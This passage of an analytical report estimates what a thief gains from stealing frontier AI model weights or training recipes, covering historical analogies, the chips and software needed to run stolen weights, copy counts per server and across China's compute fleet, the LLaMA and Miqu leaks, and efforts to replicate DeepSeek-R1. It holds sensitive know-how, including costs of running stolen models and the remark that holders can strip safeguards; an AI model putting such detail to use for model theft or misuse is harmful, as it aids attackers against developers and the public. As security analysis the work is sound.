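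Henry Wickham, a British adventurer who knew the rubber tree from living in the Amazon, delivered about 70,000 of its seeds to Kew Gardens near London in June 1876. People often call this a theft, though the operators of the rubber groves had let him collect the seeds. He got them past Brazilian port officials by describing them as botanical specimens. Fewer than 4 percent, or under 2,800, germinated, according to *Sir Clements Markhant Proposes Plantations*, a chapter of a planting manual by R. H. Lock. Kew sent nearly 2,000 seedlings to Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, that August.

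Gardeners in Ceylon then had to wait for the trees to grow. Lock records in *Hevea Brasiliensis In Ceylon* that the trees first flowered in 1881, and that the director of the botanic gardens began experimenting that year with tapping them for latex, the sap that contains the rubber. In 1883 the gardens raised 260 new seedlings, most of which went to growers on the island. Planters in Ceylon received seeds on a large scale only in 1893, 17 years after Wickham's delivery. They got about 90,000, which they too had to grow into trees. British Malaya overtook Brazil as the leading producer early in the twentieth century.

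Rubber trees made latex without anyone having to know how, but the British needed a way to extract it year after year without killing the trees. Henry Ridley, a botanist trained at Kew, developed one in Singapore, though planters at first dismissed it as impractical. Both the waiting and the experiments came after the theft, so we can't tell from the dates how much sooner the plantations would have produced if Britain had also brought over experienced Amazonian tappers.

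When the Scottish botanist Robert Fortune took tea plants from China to India for the East India Company around 1850, he recruited experienced Chinese tea makers to travel with the plants and show Indian growers what to do. Their help was needed because turning leaves into tea that people will buy takes skill in picking, heating, rolling and drying. Indian growers also came to rely heavily on a variety of tea native to Assam.

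### How close these cases come to stolen weights

The Soviet Union needed four years and a new industry to use the plans of the bomb, while hackers needed only four weeks to use the NSA's exploit. The times differ because the plans were a design and the exploit was a working artefact, a distinction that predates AI. Model weights are also working artefacts. But such artefacts vary in how soon they can be used. Wickham's rubber seeds needed no redesign, yet they took longer to yield a commercial crop than the Soviets took to build a bomb.

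Of these cases, a stolen exploit is the most like a file of weights, since a thief can copy and run either without knowing how it was made. But an exploit works only on computers that still have the flaw it targets, so a patch can make it worthless. Correcting or withdrawing a model on the developer's own servers doesn't affect a stolen copy. Even after better models appear, the copy can still do everything it could on the day of the theft.

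Cipher keys are less like weights because their owner can cancel them. If the Navy had known about Walker, it would have changed its keys and procedures, so the Soviets had to be careful how they used what they read. Solomatin said that the KGB passed little of it to North Vietnam, and only in general terms, to avoid exposing its best source. Someone who stole weights might also want to stay hidden, for fear of retaliation or tighter security at the developer, but would still have a working model if the developer found out.

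Brazil could not stop the British from using the rubber trees growing in Ceylon, much as a developer cannot stop a thief from using stolen model weights. But the trees produced seeds, so the British never had to go back for more, whereas a thief who wants the next frontier model must steal again or learn to build one.

Like cipher keys, weights need the right machine. But the thief of a frontier model must find the chips to run it, whereas one repaired KW-7 could serve for years and WannaCry ran on its victims' own computers.

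## Running a stolen model: the engineering and the evidence from released weights

To run a model from a file of its weights, somebody has to load the file onto chips, along with software that multiplies the numbers in the right order. V4-Pro, one of the largest open-weight models, is an example of what this requires. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a preview of it in April 2026 and the official version that August.

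### What the holder of a weight file needs

Anyone who runs a model must know its architecture. V4-Pro has 61 layers, each with 384 small networks called "experts", and the model selects six experts per layer for each token (a piece of text, about three-quarters of a word on average). Because of this mixture-of-experts design, V4-Pro uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters (weights) on any one token, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a profile by SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies AI chips.

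The weight file reveals part of the architecture, because the sizes of its tables of numbers show how many layers the model has and how wide they are. But it doesn't reveal every rule the model follows. For instance, DeepSeek changed the formula that scores the experts, and nobody could read the new formula directly off the weights. The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), explains it. Developers of closed models generally don't publish such explanations.

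The tokenizer cuts text into tokens and gives each one a number, because the network can process only numbers. V4-Pro's vocabulary has 129,280 entries, and with the wrong numbering the model would produce nonsense. Post-training also adapts a model to one conversation layout, with markers that show who is speaking and when the model is calling a tool. DeepSeek publishes the tokenizer and the code for the layout. A thief who stole a closed model's weights would also have to steal these small files or reconstruct them.

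Inference software loads the weights, divides the work among the chips and schedules the requests of many users. Two free programs, vLLM and SGLang, do this for most large open-weight models. The basic instructions in vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* consist of one command with about 15 settings. A closed model with a familiar architecture might need only small changes to one of these programs, but one with an unusual architecture would not run until somebody had written new code for it.

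The thief would also need scaffolding to let the model use tools, but much of it is public. DeepSeek offers ways to use V4-Pro inside Claude Code and OpenCode, two coding tools that other organisations made. A thief could use a stolen model inside such tools too, though a model that had learned to use its developer's private tools might do worse with public ones.

A thief can buy chips, memory and electricity, but may not be able to get the chips the developer designed the model for. Weights are only numbers, so in principle any chip with enough memory can use them. But the kernels, short programs that carry out each step of the calculation efficiently, work on only one make of chip. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are practically nonexistent in China, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. A thief in China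 who stole a model that ran on those chips would have to rewrite its kernels for Nvidia or Huawei hardware.

V4-Pro gives some idea of how long such a move takes. In *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) tracked its performance on several makes of chip from the day of its release. It worked at once on Nvidia's and Huawei's chips. On AMD's MI355X, each user at first got one or two tokens a second, slower than people read, and the chip could not yet use the compact number format DeepSeek had used for the weights. AMD's engineers then raised performance more than a hundredfold in about a month. They had the published architecture and could compare their results with versions that already worked. A thief might know only part of the architecture and would have to check the results against the developer's commercial service.

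Running a model on older chips is harder still. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes running V4-Flash, V4-Pro's smaller counterpart with 284 billion parameters, on four AMD accelerators that have no circuits for four-bit numbers. The engineers had to restore correct outputs before they could work on speed. They eventually served 64 requests at a time at about 21 tokens a second each.

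### From one file to a number of copies

A model with *P* parameters, each stored in *b* bytes, takes up *P* × *b* bytes of memory. At two bytes per parameter, V4-Pro would take up 3,200 gigabytes. DeepSeek stores the experts' weights in half a byte each and most of the rest in one byte, so the preview version takes up about 865 gigabytes, or 0.54 bytes per parameter.

AI servers usually hold eight chips. Eight of Nvidia's H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, which is too little for the whole model. Eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes and eight of the newer B200s have 1,536, so a single server of either type can hold it, as the cloud company Spheron points out. The server also needs memory for the running record the model keeps of every conversation. *RoofLang* (2026) puts that record at 0.275 gibibytes for a conversation of 64,000 tokens and 4.3 gibibytes for one of a million. The 670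 gigabytes left over on eight B200s would therefore hold records for at most about 2,300 of the shorter conversations or 140 of the longer ones.

Processing speed runs out well before that. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* reports 1,599 tokens per second per chip when each user receives 50 tokens a second. This figure includes the tokens that the model reads as well as those it writes, and the test used 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output. Only one token in nine is therefore output, and the number of copies that one server can run is

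*N* = (chips × tokens per second per chip × output share) ÷ speed of each copy

*N* = (8 × 1,599 × 1/9) ÷ 50 ≈ 28

A "copy" is one stream of work, such as a conversation or a coding task. All 28 copies share one set of weights in memory, and each writes about 37 words a second. If 30 tokens a second per copy is enough, the same server can run about 65 copies.

SemiAnalysis gives rental prices of $1.73 to $2.60 an hour for a B200, so the server costs about $14 to $21 an hour, and each of the 28 copies costs 49 to 73 cents an hour. Shan and colleagues estimate that each chip draws about 2.17 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other overheads, or 17 kilowatts for the server. Even a small criminal group could pay for the server and get enough electricity to run a model of this size, if it could get the weights.

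A large operation gets more output from each server. DeepSeek's *open infra index* reports that each server of eight H800 chips running the company's earlier V3 and R1 models in 2025 produced 14,800 tokens per second. Each user received 20 to 22 tokens per second, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025), which works out to about 700 copies per server. Those models were less than half the size of V4-Pro, and each copy ran more slowly. DeepSeek also processed input and generated output on separate servers, so the figure covers only the servers generating output.

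DeepSeek's many users also made its service more efficient. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, but different tokens use different experts. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains that a server with many users has to fetch nearly the whole model from memory repeatedly. This is efficient only if enough users share each expert, which in practice takes more than one server. DeepSeek produced 168 billion output tokens in a day, equivalent to some 93,000 copies running continuously. A thief with one server cannot reach that efficiency, and the figure of 28 is probably low for a thief with thousands of servers.

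Someone who wants to run only one or two copies of a model needs less than a standard AI server. *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU-GPU Hybrid Design* (2026) reports about 20 tokens a second from R1 and from the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2 on a local machine that splits the work between ordinary processors and AI chips. With two requests at once, each still got about 16 tokens a second. Frontier models are still too large to run efficiently at scale on household hardware, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) observed, but a thief may not need to run them at scale.

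The leading closed models may be larger than V4-Pro, but their developers rarely disclose sizes. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, another Chinese open-weight model of 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion per token. At half a byte each, its weights would take 1,400 gigabytes and nearly fill the memory of a server with eight B200s. A three-terabyte file would need three such servers instead of one, which is a trivial difference for a government.

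### A national fleet

Analysts often measure a country's chips in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's peak arithmetic speed with that of an H100. A B200 counts as about 2.5. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The total includes about 460,000 imported legally, 452,000 smuggled in, 904,000 from Chinese chipmakers and just over a million in data centres abroad that Chinese companies use remotely. A companion estimate, based on the needs of China's AI models, was nearly the same.

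If all of these chips served V4-Pro as well for their arithmetic speed as B200s do, China could run about four million copies at once (2.8 million ÷ 2.5 × 3.55 copies per chip). The low and high ends of the chip estimate give 2.6 million and 6.8 million copies. A tenth of the chips could run about 400,000.

Four million is probably too high, because peak arithmetic speed is a poor guide to inference speed. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports 74 tokens per second per chip when each user gets 50 tokens per second. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* reports 982, thirteen times as many, for a chip with the same peak speed but more and faster memory. If every H100-equivalent in China ran R1 only at the H100's rate, the country could run about 460,000 copies. But counting in H100-equivalents understates what some chips can do. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million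 H20s, which have about 15 percent of an H200's arithmetic speed but which ChinaTalk thinks may serve a model better than an H100.

A thief also couldn't safely use the whole fleet, because running stolen weights in a foreign data centre would mean putting the file on machines that somebody else owns and might inspect. Without remote access, the fleet shrinks to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. Within China, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of compute, though Epoch AI, a research institute, warns that this ranking is based on rated performance that the chips may not achieve in practice. DeepSeek designed V4 partly with Huawei's chips in mind, which an American developer would have no reason to do.

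A Chinese government that stole a model like V4-Pro could therefore probably run between several hundred thousand and a few million copies if it gave up most other uses of its chips.

### How soon outsiders ran leaked and published models

No one has confirmed a theft of a frontier model's weights, but two leaks and many deliberate releases show how quickly people can get somebody else's model working.

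Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. It published the code but gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them, according to Manson's *LLaMA Timeline*, which cites a leaked Google memo. On 3 March the weights appeared on the forum 4chan. By the next day a user had run the smallest model in about 22 gigabytes of chip memory, according to gHacks' *Brace for impact*. Other users put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites for sharing code and models, and Meta sent takedown requests. Somebody ran the largest version on a single A100 chip, according to *Runaway LLaMA*.

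On 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia, released llama.cpp, which stored each weight in four bits so that the smaller models would fit on a laptop. The programmer Simon Willison ran one on his own laptop that night and described it in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*. Three days later he listed what had followed in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* (2023). People had run the smallest model on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny hobby computer, at ten seconds per token, and on a phone at 26 seconds per token. A Stanford team had produced Alpaca, a version that followed instructions. By 14 March, someone had an older phone producing a token every second.

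LLaMA was an easy case because the model was small and Meta had published the code to run it. Not everyone who worked on it depended on the leak, since researchers could get the weights legally. One 4chan user who turned LLaMA into a notorious chatbot insisted that he had downloaded his copy legitimately.

In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a compressed copy of an older Mistral model. Mistral had built that model on Meta's openly available Llama 2, and the leaked file was in the format that llama.cpp uses, so people could run it immediately with software they already had.

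Large models take more work to serve efficiently. SGLang's developers say they matched the performance of DeepSeek's own system for V3 and R1 by May 2025, about four months after R1's release and two months after DeepSeek described that system publicly. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 52,300 input and 22,300 output tokens per second per server, on 12 servers of eight H100s. When V4-Pro came out in April 2026, there was no such delay on Nvidia's chips. Engineers kept improving the software, and in six weeks they raised the output of B200s from 300,000 tokens per second per megawatt to nearly 500,000.

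### Help that a thief would not get

A thief would probably be slower than these dates suggest. V4-Pro's first users had a technical report, a full configuration file and code for the message layout. Chipmakers had also prepared in advance. Nvidia's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* gives ready-made setups for its chips, and CoreWeave lent independent testers two racks of Nvidia's newest hardware when their own cluster was down. Shan and colleagues describe thousands of hours of engineering across many organisations, which shared most of the results. A thief would have to do this work in secret with its own staff.

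Outsiders also find mistakes in the software that runs a released model. TensorRT-LLM, one of Nvidia's own inference programs, contained code written for layers 4,096 numbers wide, but V4-Pro's are 7,168 wide. When the mismatch triggered an error message, Nvidia's engineers removed the check that produced it. For more than a week, the program ran V4-Pro without crashing but produced invalid text. Shan and colleagues found the fault and supplied the correction. A small secret team that made a similar mistake might have concluded that its stolen weights were corrupt or that the developer had planted them.

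Some of these handicaps matter less to a government than to an amateur. China has engineers who serve very large models every day, and they could use AI to help. *RoofLang* describes an experiment in which an AI agent, with V4-Pro as its main model, looked for better ways to run V4-Pro. A thief who needs only a few copies can also tolerate inefficient software, as long as its output is correct. The AMD case suggests that a capable team could have a fairly conventional stolen model working within days or weeks, and might need a month or more to make it efficient on unfamiliar chips. This is still much less time than it would take to train a model from a stolen recipe.

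### Whether a shortage of chips would protect the developer

Several writers have argued that the number of chips limits what a model is worth to whoever holds it. Lennart Heim applies this argument to countries in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). He compares AI systems to "virtual employees" who do office work remotely. An economy can employ only as many as its chips can run, so a country with ten times the compute can employ ten times as many, even if both countries have equally good models. Heim was writing about US-China competition, not theft, but the same limit would apply to a stolen model.

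He puts the American advantage at roughly ten to one, but his own chart shows the United States with 77 percent of the compute and China with 12 percent, which is closer to six to one. By ChinaTalk's figures, China has 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about a seventh of the 20 million that chip designers had sold worldwide, so everyone else has about six times as many. In Epoch AI's data, five American companies alone owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

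The comparison looks different if the rival is a single AI company. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. China's whole fleet is about 70 percent of that, so if its government took half the country's chips away from Chinese companies to run one stolen model, it could plausibly serve that model on the scale of a leading developer.

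Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that developers' own methods may reduce the value of stolen weights. He considers a future in which the returns from bigger training runs have levelled off and most progress comes from extra compute at the moment of use. The model might write a long chain of reasoning, for example, or attempt a problem many times. Ord suggests a rule of thumb in which

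effective scale = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

where an order of magnitude is a factor of ten. A model that uses 10,000 times the normal compute on a task therefore performs roughly as if its developer had trained it with 10^2.8, or about 600, times as much compute.

In this future, a thief of weights is only spared training the underlying model. Ord estimates that this saving shrinks about fourfold a year as chips and algorithms improve. The thief must still pay for all the inference, which would cost far more than the original training at the scale companies use leading models. If each task needs 100 times as much inference, the same chips can do only a hundredth as many tasks. The table applies this to V4-Pro, using the optimistic assumption that China's chips all perform like B200s.

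| Chips | Copies at ordinary inference | Equivalent copies if each task needs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| One server of eight B200s | 28 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 such servers | 28,000 | 280 |
| A tenth of China's fleet | 400,000 | 4,000 |
| All of China's fleet | 4 million | 40,000 |

Ord's conclusion depends on where developers put their compute. If they use inference during training to produce better examples for the next model to learn from, much of the gain ends up in the weights, and a thief gets it too. Ord also discusses this possibility and considers its effects more ambiguous. V4-Pro offers some evidence that gains of this kind can be large. The official version has the same basic structure as the preview, but DeepSeek reports that it solved 62.7 percent of the tasks on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, compared with 12.8 percent for the preview. Most of that improvement presumably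 came from further post-training. A thief who took the preview in April would have missed the improvement, but could have had it at no extra cost per task by taking the official version in August.

Extra inference can also help a thief who has only a few tasks. Ord notes that a user can spend 1,000 times the usual amount on one hard problem and the usual amount on everything else, which is impossible with pre-training. *Beyond Training* (2026) observes that such use sometimes costs as much as a small training run. That is expensive for a company with millions of customers, but a government with a single important target could afford it. Ord adds that many methods plateau however much compute they get, and that researchers have to find ways past each plateau. A thief without good researchers might therefore be unable to make full use of its chips on one problem.

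### Harms that need few copies and harms that need millions

Hacking requires few copies of a model, because a hacker can use the same exploit on any number of victims, as the WannaCry attackers did. A stolen model that could find new flaws in widely used software would be dangerous even on a single server, where 28 copies could search day and night. Someone who wanted help designing a weapon might need just one copy. Anyone who holds a model's weights can also remove its safeguards.

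Mass surveillance would take more chips. For a model to read 1,000 words a day from each of a billion people, it would have to process about 1.3 trillion tokens a day, or 15 million a second. At the rate SemiAnalysis measured for V4-Pro, fewer than 10,000 B200s could do this, which is about 1 percent of China's fleet. But most of this reading is simple enough for a smaller public model, so a government would gain little by stealing a better one.

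Heim's argument is most convincing for economic gains. Even four million copies would be only about one for every 180 Chinese workers. They would work faster than people and around the clock, but the United States could run perhaps six times as many. To overtake the American economy with stolen weights, a thief would need far more chips, and the stolen model would become outdated while the thief acquired them.

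AI research falls between these cases. A few thousand copies could greatly expand a laboratory's staff, but experiments also need chips, so the copies would compete for chips with the experiments they were meant to speed up. A country with fewer chips would reach this limit sooner.

For uses that need few copies, the thief's gain depends more on how good a model it could have downloaded for free. DeepSeek judged in its technical report that the preview of V4-Pro was about three to six months behind the best closed models on reasoning tasks. If that is right, a hacker with stolen weights would get abilities that everyone would probably have within half a year. But half a year is a long time in hacking. WannaCry's makers put a stolen exploit to use in four weeks.

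## Using a stolen training recipe: evidence from published methods and measured progress

A stolen training recipe saves the thief research, but the thief still has to repeat the training computation and may not know whether it has worked until most of the money has been spent. Published recipes give some idea of the work and the cost.

### From the recipe to a finished model

The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, publishes the data, code and methods behind its Olmo models as well as the weights. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter version took about 56 days from the start of training to evaluation, on a cluster of 1,024 H100s. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $2.75 million. Apertus, a Swiss model with 70 billion parameters, took about six million chip-hours on 4,096 H200s, or roughly two months, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for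 governments. The reported $78 million for GPT-4 suggests that frontier models cost far more.

A recipe may specify the training data without including it. Apertus was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and a thief would have to collect and clean that much text or steal it too. The proportions of different kinds of text also matter, and developers can test them on small models first. *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to choose these proportions, used about 6,600 chip-hours to train more than 7,000 trial models with 30 to 100 million parameters. Such trials produce a short list of percentages, and a thief who has the list can skip the trials.

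The thief then needs training software that works on its own machines. Stolen code helps, but many of the problems in a long training run are specific to the cluster. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) lists what went wrong when Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, a model with three billion parameters. Data reached the chips too slowly, so the engineers moved the data to drives inside the servers. Training still kept slowing down because the data-loading program was building an index that grew during the run, and they had to replace the program. They also set aside a spare server, which cut the delay after a breakdown from an hour and a half to nothing. A thief with different storage and networks would run into other problems.

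Anyone who changes the size of the model, the data or the chips also has to check that the recipe's settings still work. In Hugging Face's *SmolLM3*, for example, the engineers trained a three-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens to test a single memory-saving change to the architecture. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, is especially unpredictable. *Olmo 3* explains that the theory behind reinforcement learning is less developed, so the developers had to run several experiments to find the best settings for each base model. Their final runs took about five days, at least one of which they lost to instability.

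The hardest part of using a training recipe may be judging a half-finished model. SmolLM3 had processed a trillion tokens when its engineers noticed that it was doing worse than they expected. They had split each layer across several chips, and a bug had started every chip from the same random numbers instead of different ones. The fix took one line of code, but they had to restart the whole run.

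Published papers rarely describe what went wrong during training. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) complains that research reports show only what worked. Tunstall's lecture abstract, *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, says that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper. Published figures for compute and spending can also leave out much of the work. *LinMix* puts the experiments it reports at about 34,000 chip-hours and the whole project at about 51,000, so a third of the compute went on preliminary work and failed jobs. DeepSeek reported $5.6 million for the final training run of its V3 model, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the company could use the same chips for many other things, but a thief would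 still need to budget for more than the final run.

### Attempts to reproduce DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and published its weights and a report on the training method. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) retraces that report. DeepSeek first made an experimental version, R1-Zero, by having its V3 base model attempt problems and using simple rules to reward correct answers in the right format. It did not use a neural network as the judge, because the model might have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. R1-Zero reasoned well but was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek developed a four-stage process to make R1. The company also described two failed approaches, which could save an imitator from trying them.

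DeepSeek withheld its training datasets, its fine-tuning code and the details of its reinforcement learning (*Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility of ChatGPT, DeepSeek*, 2025). According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the company had probably filtered the data heavily and then corrected some of it.

*DAPO* (2025), by researchers at the Chinese company ByteDance and two universities, provides the clearest measure of how much these omissions lower an imitator's results. The researchers started from Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model that DeepSeek had already trained with its own method. DeepSeek's version scored 47 percent on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school mathematics competition. The researchers' version, trained with the algorithm DeepSeek had published, scored 30 percent.

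That algorithm is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same problem, each answer gets a reward *r*, and the algorithm calculates

advantage = (*r* − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of rewards in the group

It then makes the model more likely to produce answers with a positive advantage and less likely to produce the others. Suppose the model writes 16 answers and gets a reward of 1 for each correct one and −1 for each wrong one. If four are correct, the average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58.

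Anyone can program this from the formula, but *DAPO* describes several ways it goes wrong in a long training run. For example, if all 16 answers to a problem are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This happens more often as the model improves. *DAPO*'s solution is to discard problems that the model always solves or always fails, and draw new ones until the batch is full.

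They also found that the model soon stopped exploring and gave nearly identical answers. GRPO limits how much one update can change a token's probability, usually to 20 percent of its current value. A token with a probability of 1 percent can therefore rise only to 1.2 percent, while one at 90 percent has no effective limit, so unusual ideas rarely become more common. Raising the upper limit to 28 percent helped. Changing how the algorithm treated answers that ran past the maximum length also helped, because it had been penalizing sound reasoning for being long. Another change gave long answers more influence on training.

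Adding these changes one after another raised the score from 30 percent to 36, 38, 41, 42 and finally 50 percent. The largest gain, from 42 to 50, came from discarding problems the model learned nothing from, though the size of each gain may depend on the order in which the researchers added the changes. They published the result in March 2025, about eight weeks after R1's release.

The researchers suspected that DeepSeek had left critical details out of its report. A thief who took DeepSeek's code would presumably have those details, so the drop from 47 to 30 overstates how hard a stolen recipe would be to use. But the people who closed the gap in eight weeks were experts at a large AI company. Their result also covers only mathematics, on a model about a twentieth the size of R1.

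Hugging Face's *Open R1*, a public attempt to rebuild R1's whole training process, had three steps: distil R1's reasoning into smaller models, reproduce the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, and go through all the stages from base model to finished product. Four months after R1's release, the project had announced that only the first step was complete. Its seven-billion-parameter model matched or slightly beat DeepSeek's equivalent on three of four tests and scored 89.0 against 93.5 on the fourth. Hugging Face trained it on 350,000 worked solutions written by R1 itself, which a thief with R1's recipe but without the model could not have generated.

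*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey, reports that many replication studies reach performance comparable to R1's with similar procedures and open data. Two months earlier, *DAPO* had said that the research community was still struggling with replication. The difference may be due partly to time and partly to what counts as a replication, because the survey covers both training on worked examples and reinforcement learning. The efforts also vary a lot in ambition. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) describes one that is a Chinese-language tutorial for reproducing R1-Zero's behaviour.

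### Recipes published in full

Olmo comes closer to a theft in which the thief gets everything, because anyone with about a thousand H100s can try to repeat the run with the original data and code. But the people who trained Olmo also wrote the recipe, so the project is better evidence of the resources needed to follow a complete recipe than of how well outsiders would follow it. Even they had trouble. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the previous generation, has a chapter on keeping training stable and an appendix on difficulties with the one-billion-parameter version.

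Open recipes also limit what a thief could gain by stealing the recipe for a modest model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* compares models by their performance and the compute used to train them. By its own figures, no model in the comparison did better than OLMo 2 with the same compute or less. A small group that wants to train a 32-billion-parameter model therefore already has a good free recipe. Stealing one makes more sense for someone who wants to train at a scale where nobody publishes a complete recipe.

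### What better methods are worth

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. This implies that methods became about 2.8 times as efficient each year, and 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

A newer estimate is about twice as fast. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They assumed that

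*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

where *C* is a model's capability, *F* is its training compute and *b* is the quality of the methods. The constant *k* says how much capability extra compute buys. To find it, they compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, since models in the same generation shared a recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the best models of their time, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

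This figure is very uncertain. One Llama generation gives a factor of 4 and another gives 20, and the range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. Ho and colleagues also assumed that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, but did not have enough data to test this in detail.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with small models and concluded that it is wrong. They removed improvements from a modern transformer, first one at a time and then in combination. Most improvements saved less than half the compute on their own. Combined with the switch to the transformer, the improvements made training 7.9 times as efficient. This was less than the 21.7 times they got by multiplying the separate gains, because the improvements partly overlapped. Even after adding other researchers' estimates for methods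 they hadn't tested, they could explain a gain of less than 100 times at small scale, far less than 22,000.

Most of the missing gain seems to appear only when developers use a lot of compute. The transformer replaced an older architecture, the LSTM. In the experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The trend gives a factor of about 350 when extrapolated to the largest compute budgets of 2023. A corrected rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more data adds another factor of 3.7 at that scale. Altogether, the extrapolation accounts for a gain of about 3,400 times.

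This extrapolation needs caution because the experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, and the compute budgets of 2023 were about a million times larger. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated this kind of scale effect to be negligible in historical data. The extrapolation also stops at 2023, before reasoning models, and leaves out most improvements in data. If it is right, though, a celebrated method might hardly help a thief who has little compute.

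*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding and gives an extreme model of it,

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

in which *T* is training compute and *A* is the quality of the algorithms. Algorithms better than the available compute can use add nothing. Say a leader has *A* = 100 and *T* = 100, for a capability of 10,000, and a thief has 10 of each, for a capability of 100. If the thief steals the leader's algorithms, *A* rises to 100, but the smaller of the two numbers is still 10 and the capability stays at 100. The paper also suggests a less fundamental explanation, which is that developers were scaling up and so looked for methods that work at scale. A leader's recipe would then suit a leader's cluster because that is what its authors designed it for.

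These results bear on an older argument that stealing ideas about AI achieves little. It rests on the scaling hypothesis, which holds that existing techniques would produce far more powerful AI if developers made the networks large enough. If so, a rival mainly lacks chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put recent growth at about threefold a year from algorithms and fivefold from training compute. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about 40 percent of that growth, or just over half at the newer sixfold rate. These shares look too large to dismiss, but they don't show that many of the ideas help only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found. Scaling up also takes a great deal of engineering know-how, which spies can steal too. The argument therefore applies best to countries with few chips, and a country that already has large clusters could gain a lot from stolen ideas.

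### A recipe that triples efficiency

Suppose a leading developer finds a training recipe that needs a third as much compute as the best methods available elsewhere, and a thief steals it. The table shows the thief's effective compute (its compute adjusted for the quality of its methods) as a share of the leader's. The last column assumes that the recipe's gain shrinks steadily as compute falls and disappears at a hundredth of the leader's compute. This assumption is arbitrary, but it gives an idea of how much scale-dependence could matter.

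| Thief's own compute | Effective compute without the recipe | With the recipe, if it works equally well at every scale | With the recipe, if the gain fades at small scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A tenth of the leader's | 3% | 10% | 6% |
| A third of the leader's | 11% | 33% | 26% |

A thief with no cluster gets nothing until it rents or buys one. Those with clusters do gain, but they don't catch up. If the leader's training run takes three months, the thief with a third of the compute needs nine months to match it, instead of 27. The thief with a tenth needs 30 months instead of 90, by which time the model would be badly out of date. (China, with about a sixth of American compute, falls between the two.)

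According to the figures from Ho and colleagues, tripling effective compute adds 0.168 × log 3, or 0.18 points of capability, and the best models have been improving by 0.55 points a year. The recipe therefore saves a thief about four months. If both sides train for equally long, a thief with a tenth of the leader's compute goes from about twelve months behind to eight, and a thief with a third goes from eight to four. If the gain fades at small scale, the thief with a tenth saves only about two months and the thief with a third about three. Using the lowest and highest Llama values of *k* changes the full four-month saving to three or five months.

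A major espionage operation that stole a training recipe could gain more than the four months in the example, because the saving recurs with each new run. The example also leaves out what the thief saves by not repeating the trials that led to the recipe. For a developer that spends more on experiments than on final runs, that saving could matter more than the threefold gain.

### Finding out whether the recipe is any good

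Anyone who steals weights can quickly test them by running the model on a standard set of problems to see whether it performs as well as the developer's public service. Renting a server for this costs perhaps $20 an hour. The test may fail at first because of faulty software, but it is cheap to repeat.

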